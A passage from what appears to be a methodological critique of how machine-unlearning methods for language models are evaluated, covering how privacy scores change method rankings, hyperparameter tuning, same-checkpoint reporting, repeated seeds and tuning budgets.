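| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Gradient difference ranks last when the score includes privacy and first when it doesn't. Without privacy, the retrained model, the standard for perfect deletion, would rank behind six of the eight methods. Methods would score higher for suppressing the deleted answers far below the level of a model that never saw them.

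This also affects the ranking that includes privacy, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out because their privacy scores require a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have. But this selection favours settings that forget too much, which the final ranking then penalises. NPO's low rank could therefore be partly due to how they tuned it.

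### What a utility claim needs

Readers can check a claim about utility only if the paper plots utility against forgetting at regular points during training, for several retain weights and learning rates, with the original model and, where one exists, the retrained model on the same plot. Zhang and colleagues come close, plotting both scores after every gradient step for the smallest TOFU forget set and after every epoch for the larger ones. When 5 per cent of the authors are to be forgotten, an epoch is six or seven steps, so a brief peak could fall between measurements. The stopping rule doesn't matter if one method's curve lies above another's throughout, but if the curves cross, the paper should state which level of forgetting its conclusion applies to.

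Each point needs separate utility scores for adjacent and distant knowledge, because an average can hide a severe loss in one of them. The scores should come from questions that weren't in the retain term's training data, like Wang and colleagues' 400 questions.

Privacy and utility results must come from the same checkpoint. A paper that takes its best utility from one epoch and its best privacy from another reports a combination that no single checkpoint achieved. If the developer blends the unlearned model with the original, they must repeat the privacy test, because moving the weights back towards the original could make the deleted records recognisable again.

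Repeated runs show which differences are larger than chance alone would produce. Zhang and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, and Das and Roy over three. LOCUS kept 1.8 points more utility than the representation-based method. That is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, which with only three runs of each falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparisons of single runs are even less reliable. Wang and colleagues' tuning results list the same NPO settings twice for the 5 per cent deletion, with blended forget scores of 0.50 and 0.61. If nothing else differed between those runs, a gap of 0.1 between two methods could be noise.

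A report of the tuning budget should state how many settings the researchers tried for each method, the ranges they searched, and the score and data they used to choose the best one. Dorna and colleagues state that each method had 27 trials, but the settings they list for gradient difference make only 20 combinations. They argue that tuning on the forget set is legitimate because a developer knows exactly what the model must forget. That argument doesn't extend to the questions that measure utility. These questions represent everything else the model should still know, so choosing settings by the model's score on them would make the final result look better than it is.
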